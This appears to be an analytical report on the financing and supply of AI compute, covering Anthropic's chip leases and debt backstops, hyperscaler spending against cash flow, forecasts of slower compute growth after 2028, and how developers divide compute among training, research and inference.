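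Anthropic also has about $250 billion in cash and bank credit, enough to pay more than half of its commitments through 2030 before counting any revenue. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including bank credit lines, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune. Its initial public offering in November and a $26 billion private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together raised about $105 billion, going by the figures in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

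Investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer even though the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. At the resulting valuation of $1.5 trillion, $140 billion is about 9% of the company. But before the sale, some investors had cut their valuation from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in about a week. A developer planning to fund a system by selling shares could find them worth a quarter less by the time it needed the money.

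### The loans for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans connected with the plan. Lenders arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. AI XPV Platform, a company set up only for this deal, borrows the money from investors led by Apollo-managed funds, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loan. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so the amount they have at risk never much exceeds the value of the chips they could seize.

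If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs with Google, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers most of the lenders' remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, a promise called a "backstop". Broadcom lends no money, but it could reportedly owe up to $29 billion.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
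| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% overstates the value of the backstop, because the B lenders are also repaid last and would have charged more for that even if Broadcom had covered them.

The gap in interest rates also makes little difference to repayments, since yearly payments on a five-year loan are only about 8% higher at 8.5% than at 5.75%. If lenders would supply any amount at 8.5%, a developer could do without Broadcom's backstop. But only 13% of the debt came without the backstop, and nobody knows whether lenders would have provided the rest on those terms.

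The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of computing power. Separate companies borrow to build them, and the cloud company Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders to one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, still charge 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because construction could run late and partly because Google's support has limits. Google's promise takes effect only when the lease begins, so it doesn't cover a building that never opens.

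These loans are good evidence that a developer can get chips without having the revenue or cash to buy them. Lenders will pay for the chips years ahead if a strong supplier takes much of the risk. A $140 billion system would need about three programs of this size. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone say they want to finance more than 20 GW through 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt.

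The loans are weaker evidence that lending can keep growing at recent rates. Anthropic has made few of the payments yet, so the arrangement hasn't been through a downturn. It also relies on promises from Broadcom and Google, whose ability to make them is limited. Those promises would come due if Anthropic defaulted, which would probably happen only if demand for AI fell sharply. The chips would then sell for less, and Broadcom's own sales would suffer. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warns in UA.News that TPUs may be particularly hard to rent out again because fewer companies use them than use Nvidia's chips.

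Lenders took more risk on a second loan, announced in October 2026. It provides $63 billion for chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease from 2027. Broadcom's backstop covers losses only up to 72.5% of the outstanding debt. Broadcom would pay at most about $43 billion, or 68% of the loan, compared with 84% in the first deal. The second loan is also nearly twice as large as the first, and the banks and Blackstone agreed to it during a sell-off in technology shares.

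Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can also cover some of its lease payments by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. This lets Anthropic delay paying cash for its chips in a bad year, but the interest rate is 9%, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says supplier guarantees like these protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

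### The companies that own the chips

The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, are the first to pay for much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute. They buy the chips and recover the money from customers over several years. Until recently they could fund these purchases from their own profits.

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital expenditure, twice as much as a year earlier, while their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that this was the first time spending exceeded cash in data going back to 2011. Epoch AI had projected in June that this would happen in the third quarter.

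The hyperscalers have little left to cut elsewhere. They cut share buybacks by 83% to $13.6 billion and kept paying $37 billion in dividends. Stopping both would save about $67 billion a year, less than Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter. So Amazon borrowed $48.1 billion that quarter, while Alphabet borrowed $29 billion and sold $12.4 billion of shares. Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

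Shareholders have begun to object to heavy AI spending. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, their largest one-day fall ever. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) attributes the fall only partly to AI spending, and also to disappointing advertising revenue and a $5.2 billion European fine. Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year, and Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses grew 48% and 39%. Customers clearly want the new capacity, but they may not pay enough, for long enough, to justify building it.

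How much the hyperscalers will have to borrow depends mostly on how quickly their spending grows. Their operating cash flow grew 29% over the past year and will probably be about $750 billion in 2026. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about $970 billion in 2027 and $1.25 trillion in 2028.

If the trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) continued, capital expenditure would be just over $1 trillion in 2027, and the companies could pay for nearly all of it from cash flow. 王 cites an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion for that year, which would exceed cash flow by about $330 billion. If spending grew by the same factor again in 2028, it would reach $2.3 trillion and the gap would be over $1 trillion.

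A $330 billion gap looks manageable. Companies had sold about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October 2026, nearly twice the total for 2025, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). That figure comes from the research arm of a cryptocurrency exchange. Raising over $1 trillion in one year would be much harder. The ratings agency S&P expects the largest data-center companies to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect their cash flow to recover until 2029.

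### The risk of buying too early

Developers might also choose to spend less than they could raise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that buying too much compute too early could ruin a company. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gives the reasoning in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026). Small differences in monthly growth compound into very different revenue a year or two later, and Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead.

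Suppose a developer with Anthropic's $68 billion in annual revenue expects that revenue to grow 10% a month. In 18 months it would reach $378 billion a year. If the developer planned to spend 58% of this on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, it would order $219 billion of compute a year. If revenue grew only 5% a month, it would reach $164 billion a year, and the compute bill alone would exceed it by $55 billion.

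Buying too little is also costly, but a developer can survive it. When Anthropic ran short of compute in the third quarter, it took on $5 billion of short-term compute at a higher price. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell, but it still had cash left over. A cautious developer will therefore order less than its best guess of what it will need, especially under take-or-pay contracts.

Anthropic has reduced the danger in two ways. Its $250 billion could cover a shortfall of $55 billion a year for more than four years. It could also cancel its agreements with SpaceXAI, which would save about $37 billion a year at full delivery. That is almost exactly the yearly cost of a $140 billion system, so Anthropic has already accepted an expense of that size, though one it can cancel.

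### Which limit comes first

Physical supply looks like the tighter limit through 2027. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. It was paying extra for short-term compute, which would make little sense if money were the main problem. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter and cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Anthropic told investors that compute would be the main limit on advanced AI. It had an interest in saying so while selling shares, but its behavior fits the claim.

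The same is probably true of the largest training system in 2028. Anthropic alone could raise $140 billion, but no site that Epoch AI tracks comes close to 5 GW by early 2028. The money arrived too late to change this, because companies planned those sites in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic together earned between $2 billion and $30 billion a year and committing to a 5 GW site would have been reckless. Some of the physical shortage in 2028 will therefore result from earlier financial caution.

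Funding for the industry as a whole is much less certain in 2028. If capital expenditure grows about 30% a year, in line with the hyperscalers' cash flow, there should be enough money. If it nearly doubles each year, lenders and shareholders would have to provide over $1 trillion in 2028, and money could easily run short before chips do. The outcome will probably depend on revenue. Combined revenue above $300 billion a year by August 2027 is possible, according to You and Bye, and at that level lenders would have little reason to stop lending. A year of weak growth could shut riskier borrowers out of the bond market long before the hyperscalers ran out of money.

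Smaller cloud companies would probably run short of money first. Anthropic has contracts worth about $86 billion with two of them, Nscale and Lambda, which have to pay for data centers and chips before Anthropic's rent arrives. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might not receive all the compute it had contracted for if its partners couldn't fund the chips. For a developer, this would have the same effect as a chip shortage.

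## Growth after spending stops rising

If developers stop increasing what they spend on training systems, training compute will still grow, but much more slowly. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much more slowly in three steps:

1. Unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, developers can't keep multiplying their spending after about 2028 or 2029.
2. Once spending is flat, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55.
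3. At 1.4 times a year, repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 takes about 22 years, until 2050.

The 22 years come from a logarithm:

years = ln(total growth) ÷ ln(growth per year)

A 2,000-fold increase takes 6 years at growth of 3.55x per year (ln 2,000 / ln 3.55 = 7.6 / 1.27) and 22.6 years at 1.4x per year (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 7.6 / 0.336).

Nesov is describing what would happen if neither reinforcement learning nor anything else made AI transformative before the mid-2040s, which he doesn't particularly expect but can't rule out. In that case, he also expects the second 2,000-fold increase to improve pretraining less than the first, because developers will have run out of new natural text.

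### Whether spending has to stop

If Nesov's trend continued, the cost of the largest system would rise from $770 billion in 2030 to $4.3 trillion in 2032 and $24 trillion in 2034. The last figure is about a fifth of the world's current yearly output. Unless the economy starts growing far faster, this growth in cost has to end at some point, and the disagreement is about when.

Nesov's date depends on how much AI companies can earn. He thinks that if AI stays about as capable as it was in 2025, the winning companies might each earn around $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do. If AI gets much better, the market becomes some share of the world's spending on labor, which totals tens of trillions of dollars a year. A commenter replied that such estimates are very speculative, and that investors will look at what the previous round of spending earned. The *International AI Safety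 Report 2026* (2026) says that if investments on this scale fail to produce revenue, companies may cut back sharply, and training compute would then grow much more slowly than its recent fivefold a year.

Revenue growth was mixed in late 2026. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

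PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic is targeting $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028. A $140 billion system would cost about $37.5 billion a year, or a fifth of that revenue, and a $770 billion system would take all of it. So the first premise looks right for 2030, unless revenue far exceeds Anthropic's target.

But growth in spending will probably slow rather than stop. If a developer's revenue doubled between 2028 and 2030, the same fifth of it would pay for a $280 billion system. Spending would then grow by a factor of 1.4 a year, and training compute would roughly double each year. The industry's total spending already shows signs of slower growth. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion in capital expenditure by the hyperscalers in 2027,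 which is at most 1.6 times what the four largest plan to spend in 2026.

### How fast price-performance improves

The long-run data support a factor of 1.4 a year. In Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning, which is a factor of 1.40 a year. For all GPUs, it doubled every 2.46 years, or a factor of 1.33 a year.

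Performance per dollar has recently grown a little faster. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and finds growth of 1.49 times a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. This measure excludes gains from switching to lower precision. But most of the improvement came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. The growth rate is the same over a longer period, as Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

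Small changes in the rate move the date by years:

| Growth per year | Assumption | Years to grow 2,000-fold | Date, starting from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | Hardware progress slows by about half | 41.7 | 2070 |
| 1.33x | Long-run trend for all GPUs | 27.0 | 2055 |
| 1.4x | Long-run trend for machine-learning GPUs | 22.6 | 2050 |
| 1.49x | Trend in AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 19.1 | 2047 |
| 1.55x | Chip output and efficiency both grow | 17.3 | 2045 |
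| 2x | Spending also grows 1.4x a year | 11.0 | 2039 |

For forecasts up to 2031, these differences matter much less than whether spending keeps growing. If training compute reaches 2,500 times GPT-4's in 2028 and then grows 1.4 times a year, it will be about 6,900 times GPT-4's in 2031. At 1.55 times a year, it will be about 9,300 times. If spending keeps rising and compute continues to grow 3.55 times a year, it will be about 112,000 times.

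### The supply-side estimate

The 1.55 in the table comes from the commenter who broke down compute growth by factory output. Once AI companies can't take more wafers from other products and the largest run's share of the chips stops rising, the commenter expects chip output to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and computing speed per square millimeter of silicon by a factor of 1.2, which multiply to 1.56. The commenter said this might be optimistic and that 1.2 for each was quite possible, which would give 1.44, almost the same as Nesov's rate.

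Nesov doubted that world chip output is a good guide to what one company can afford. He accepted a rate of about 1.55 times a year instead because the richest companies get richer over 20 years even without a transformative technology. The largest projects of the dot-com boom, by telecom companies such as Global Crossing, cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. He compared these with the roughly $80 billion a year that a hyperscaler could afford in 2025 and settled on spending growth of 1.1 times a year. With price-performance growing 1.4 times a year, that gives about 1.55 and a date near 2045.

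His comparison is already out of date, but newer figures support the same rate. Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026, roughly ten times the cost of the largest dot-com projects. Tenfold growth in 26 years is 1.09 times a year. (Amazon's total includes warehouses, so the true figure for computing is lower.)

Nesov thinks that a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 would bankrupt many AI companies, and that investment would fall in the early 2030s before growing again from a lower level.

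### One-time savings

Developers could also get more compute from a flat budget by cutting costs, the largest of which is the profit margin on chips. Nesov's upper estimate is that this margin makes up 60% of a system's cost, which assumes that 90% of the price of an H100 server is margin. A later reply puts Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data center.

Buildings and power equipment also last longer than chips. Nesov imagines a developer building a new 5 GW project every two years. Each project costs $200 billion, including $60 billion for buildings and power equipment. Once the developer can put new chips in its old buildings, it can spend that $60 billion on hardware instead. Training runs could get longer too.

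| Change | Extra compute | Time saved at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| No chip margins, upper estimate | 2.6x | 2.8 years |
| No chip margins, lower estimate | 1.3x | 0.9 years |
| Reusing buildings and power equipment | 1.4x | 1.1 years |
| Runs of 8.6 months instead of 3.5 | 2.5x | 2.7 years |

Even with the upper estimate for margins, together these save less than seven of the 22 years. Developers may also use up some of them before 2029. Nesov points out that if margins fall early, more of the growth happens this decade, making the contrast with the following decades even sharper.

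### Whether hardware progress needs rising investment

The savings above depend on chips improving at their old rate after spending levels off, but one commenter thinks improvement would slow, possibly to nearly zero. Each improvement in chips has required more researchers and money than the last, and AI chip sales now provide much of that money. If spending on AI chips stopped growing, spending on chip research would stop growing too.

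Another commenter estimates that denser transistors contribute a factor of about 1.25 to the 1.35-fold yearly gain in computing speed per unit of silicon, and better chip design a factor of about 1.1. That commenter expects density to keep rising, but more slowly, by an average of 1.1–1.2 times a year through 2045. Sales of phones and other products might also fund some of the research behind these gains.

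Nesov answers that advances in chipmaking take many years, so spending between 2022 and 2030 may still lead to better chips well into the 2030s. He also notes that Moore's law has survived in its price-performance form, even though people have found it hard to predict at any given time what would keep it going.

Assuming zero gains seems too pessimistic, because flat spending at the 2028 level would still pay for far more research than the industry did in 2022. But if each gain costs more than the last, a constant research budget will produce smaller gains each year. A rate of 1.4 for two decades therefore seems optimistic rather than neutral, at least if spending stays completely flat.

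### Flat spending still adds chips

A developer with a flat budget still buys chips every year, adding to the ones it already has. This is one of Epoch AI's reasons for arguing that a slowdown in compute growth would not mean a "wall" for AI progress in 2029.

Suppose a fleet has been growing 2.5 times a year and reaches 100 units of computing power when spending levels off. It had 40 units a year earlier, so the developer bought 60 in the last year. The same money then buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year:

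| Years after spending levels off | Bought that year | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 2.5x |
| 1 | 84 | 184 | 1.84x |
| 2 | 118 | 302 | 1.64x |
| 3 | 165 | 466 | 1.55x |
| 4 | 230 | 697 | 1.49x |
| 5 | 323 | 1,019 | 1.46x |

After five years the fleet is ten times as large, while new purchases are 5.4 times as large. If chips wear out or become too expensive to run after five years, the total is about 920, which hardly changes the result. The fleet's growth rate falls toward 1.4 times a year, so its extra gain over new purchases equals only about two years of growth at that rate.

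Nesov's calculation is for a single new system bought with a fixed budget, and the compute of such a system grows by a factor of 1.4 a year from the start. The largest training run could do better than this only if the developer linked several generations of chips in one run or moved its other work onto the older chips.

### When AI progress would slow

Slower growth in compute would take time to show up in models. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will be obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems well, and researchers can keep finding better algorithms for a while with the computing power they have. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if companies froze both compute and hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its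 current rate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a formal model of the same question. They measure progress by the "time horizon" that the research organization METR uses: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model has two equations:

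time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the quality of algorithms. F is a function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. A higher β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments.

In the long run, A's growth rate is proportional to E's. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute's growth factor fell from 3.55 to 1.4, its continuous growth rate would fall by almost three quarters, and the time horizon would double about every 26 months instead of every seven.

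Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows around 2028. In the model, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it happens at the slower rate.

The evidence for strict proportionality is limited. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizons rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, but leveled off somewhat at the top. The paper doesn't treat this evidence as decisive.

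They also expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months, whereas the commenter guessed two or three years. Much of that disagreement is about the value of β. In their equations, if experimental compute stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after 1/(β × a) years, where a is the current continuous rate. They estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, so a is 1.25. The rate would then halve in about ten months if β is 1, or in 2.4 years if β is one third, which fits the commenter's guess. The equations also leave out the time needed to install chips and to train and release a model, so a lag of at least a year seems likely.

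### What would defeat the argument

Revenue that kept pace with spending would postpone the slowdown. A developer that put a fifth of its revenue into a $770 billion system would need about $1 trillion a year, a few percent of what the world pays for labor. AI that could replace or assist a large share of office workers might earn that much. But on the same trend, a system would cost more than five times as much by 2032, so even very high revenue would sustain the trend for only a few more years.

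AI could also speed up hardware progress. If AI raised the yearly gain from chip design from a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, price-performance would improve by a factor of about 1.65 a year, and the 2050 date would move up to about 2043. Gains from denser transistors would be harder to speed up because they depend on new factory equipment. To keep compute growing by a factor of 3.55 a year for decades, AI would have to help build factories, power plants and chips so quickly that the whole economy grew much faster than it does now.

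AI systems might also take over so much of AI research that algorithms improve rapidly without more compute, which researchers call a "software-only singularity". Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that experimental compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. A software-only singularity would not change Nesov's estimate of compute growth, but AI could improve quickly through the 2030s even if compute grew only by a factor of 1.4 a year.

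## How developers divide compute between research, training and inference

A developer with ten times as many chips won't necessarily do a training run ten times as large, because experiments, data generation and serving customers take up most of the chips' time.

### The share that goes to final training runs

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares what three developers spent on final training runs with their total spending on compute for research and development (R&D), which includes those runs.

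| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of their final runs, Epoch AI took the training compute of the models they released and converted it to dollars:

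cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI assumes 15–35% utilization and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. Under those assumptions, a training run of 1e24 FLOP on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, could cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Because developers pay for R&D some months before a model comes out, Epoch AI matched each spending period with models released one quarter later.

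MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which Epoch AI estimated cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. The utilization for reinforcement learning (RL) is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives it as 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make each RL operation cost about three times as much.

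These figures are shares of spending. Final training runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time when jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs. If the rest of OpenAI's R&D had half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would have done about 17% of the operations with 9.6% of the spending.

A training run can use a large share of a developer's chips for a few months and account for a small share of its compute spending for the year. For example, a run that uses a quarter of a fleet for three and a half months takes about 7% of the fleet's yearly capacity. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used the equivalent of about 15% of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet for 90 to 120 days, or 4–5% of that fleet's yearly capacity.

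### Research and inference

Most developers' remaining compute goes to inference for customers. According to press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI took to mean all R&D compute. The same reports gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which would put the cost of inference at the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls these figures somewhat speculative because it is unclear exactly what the reported figures include.

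Anthropic spent $1.02 billion on compute for serving customers in the first half of 2025, or 44% of its compute bill, according to its prospectus. Epoch AI's estimate for the full year was 40%. Anthropic doesn't publish a split between training and other research, but Tom's Hardware estimated the rest from the accounts.

| Developer | Period | R&D and internal use | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
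| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | About 50% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | At least 52% | Up to 49%, including free users |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66% | Up to 34%, including free users |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

The OpenAI rows combine estimates of the company's R&D compute spending ($5 billion in 2024 and about $8 billion in 2025) with its reported cloud bills for those years ($6.8 billion and $16.3 billion). Epoch AI also used these bills to check its estimate of OpenAI's fleet. On these figures, R&D compute spending grew by 60% in 2025, while the rest of its compute spending grew more than fourfold. About two thirds of the total increase therefore went to inference.

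Compute cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and employees' own use of Claude. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so it was choosing to do research with chips that could have earned revenue.

OpenAI has published no comparable accounts for 2026.

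Google and Meta also use many of their AI chips outside their AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used about half of Google's operating AI chips in 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e, with a plausible range of one third to two thirds. It used perhaps 1 million of these for R&D. Meta's AI lab had roughly half of the company's chips, and recommendation systems used most of the rest. Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

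### Why experiments take so much

Developers run experiments to find out which ideas are worth using in a final run. A change to the model's design might help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so researchers test it at several sizes to see whether it still helps as the model grows. Suppose they test an idea in runs with 1%, 3% and 10% of the final run's compute. Those runs add up to 14% of the final run's compute, so testing 20 ideas this way takes 2.8 times as much compute as the final run. Most of the ideas will probably fail, but the developer can't know which in advance.

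In Epoch AI's split, R&D compute also includes training runs for models that are never released, however large the runs are. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and then didn't release it.

Another big use is synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes. In the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean guesses that OpenAI used an average of 50,000 H100s for this throughout 2024. In his example, GPT-4o generates 500 trillion tokens, and OpenAI keeps about one in 16 after searching and grading them, leaving roughly 30 trillion. Generating text and discarding most of it takes a lot of compute, even when each token takes little.

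A developer behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked. It can read published papers, study other companies' models or train on their output. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which fits the higher share of compute that MiniMax uses for final training runs. But Z.ai is also behind the leaders and its share is close to OpenAI's, so Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive.

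### The split in *AI 2027*

Dean also gave his best guess at how the leading company would divide its compute through 2027.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
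| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

He expected 28% of compute to go to serving customers in 2026. Anthropic's share in the first half of the year was close to that, at 27% for paying customers, or up to 34% including free users.

Dean's split of R&D compute looks wrong. He attributed 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs and 4% to experiments, but Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending that year. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because Dean's training runs could include models that OpenAI never released. But his 40% was meant to cover a single pretraining run of 3e26 FLOP and a lot of RL, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only about a fifth of that number of FLOP.

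The late-2027 column describes a company whose AI systems do most of the research. They would come up with ideas much faster than the company could test them, so Dean moves chips to experiments. He gives only 6% to running the AI researchers, because adding more would leave too little compute for their experiments. If he is right, a developer that automates its research may give a smaller share of its fleet to training runs, even as the fleet grows quickly.

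### Inference as a rival for chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much inference the world's chips could do. It considers a hypothetical case in which all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 serve Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. These chips, about 3.4 million Blackwells, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then adjusted the results to match 111 benchmark runs on real hardware.

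| Type of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Capacity (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| Long coding session | 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing much faster. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and the total for all providers has grown at about the same rate, according to an outside estimate.

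But these totals alone don't show that a shortage is close. All providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, counting input and output. At eight input tokens per output token, that is about 560 million output tokens a second, or 3% of the capacity for general use. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would take more than three years to reach capacity.

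Coding agents could use up the capacity much sooner. These models work through a task in many steps and often have to read a large amount of code and earlier work at each one. Epoch AI estimates that about 14 million software engineers use AI every day. If they all used as much as employees at Meta or the heaviest users at Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the Blackwells could supply in long coding sessions. Developers also keep many of their chips for research, and Epoch AI thinks the most expensive models, such as GPT-5.5, are much larger than Kimi K2.6.

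The shortage was already visible in 2026, when GPU rental prices rose about 30%. Anthropic cut usage quotas at peak hours and gave customers incentives to use Claude at other times. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third, which Sacra reports the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute.

The supply of inference is growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index of agent capacity also counts memory and the connections between chips, which often limit agents more than arithmetic does. A given number of FLOP/s therefore now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so developers can serve more customers without taking a larger share of their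 FLOP/s from training.

Better models can also reduce the inference compute each task needs. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price and partly by running more efficiently. But cheaper tasks attract more use, so the efficiency gains may not free many chips.

### Inference as a source of money

Developers can use the inference revenue left after serving customers to buy more chips. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 2% of its revenue after the costs of serving customers, marketing and paying the cloud companies that resell Claude. That was about two cents for every dollar of compute it used to serve customers. A year later it kept 66%, or about $4.50 for every dollar of that compute.

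Inference therefore funded almost none of Anthropic's research in early 2025. In the first half of 2026, the money left over from inference was about $10.8 billion, enough to pay for all the compute for training, research and internal use, with nearly $5 billion left for staff and other costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs rose 300%.

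Anthropic orders compute so far ahead that its fleet is more or less fixed in the short run, so revenue from customers can't add chips to a training run that starts next month. During that time, each chip that serves customers is unavailable for training, except perhaps when demand is low, such as at night. Over two or three years, revenue can pay for more chips. A developer that used some of its chips for customers in 2026 may therefore have a much larger fleet in 2028 than one that used them all for research.

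Inference revenue can fund more training only if there are chips to buy. While memory is scarce, much of the extra revenue goes into higher prices. Across the industry, inference therefore competes with training more than it funds it until factories can expand. After that, the revenue could pay for growth that wouldn't otherwise happen. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annualized rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026, by You and Bye's estimate, much faster than either company's compute spending.

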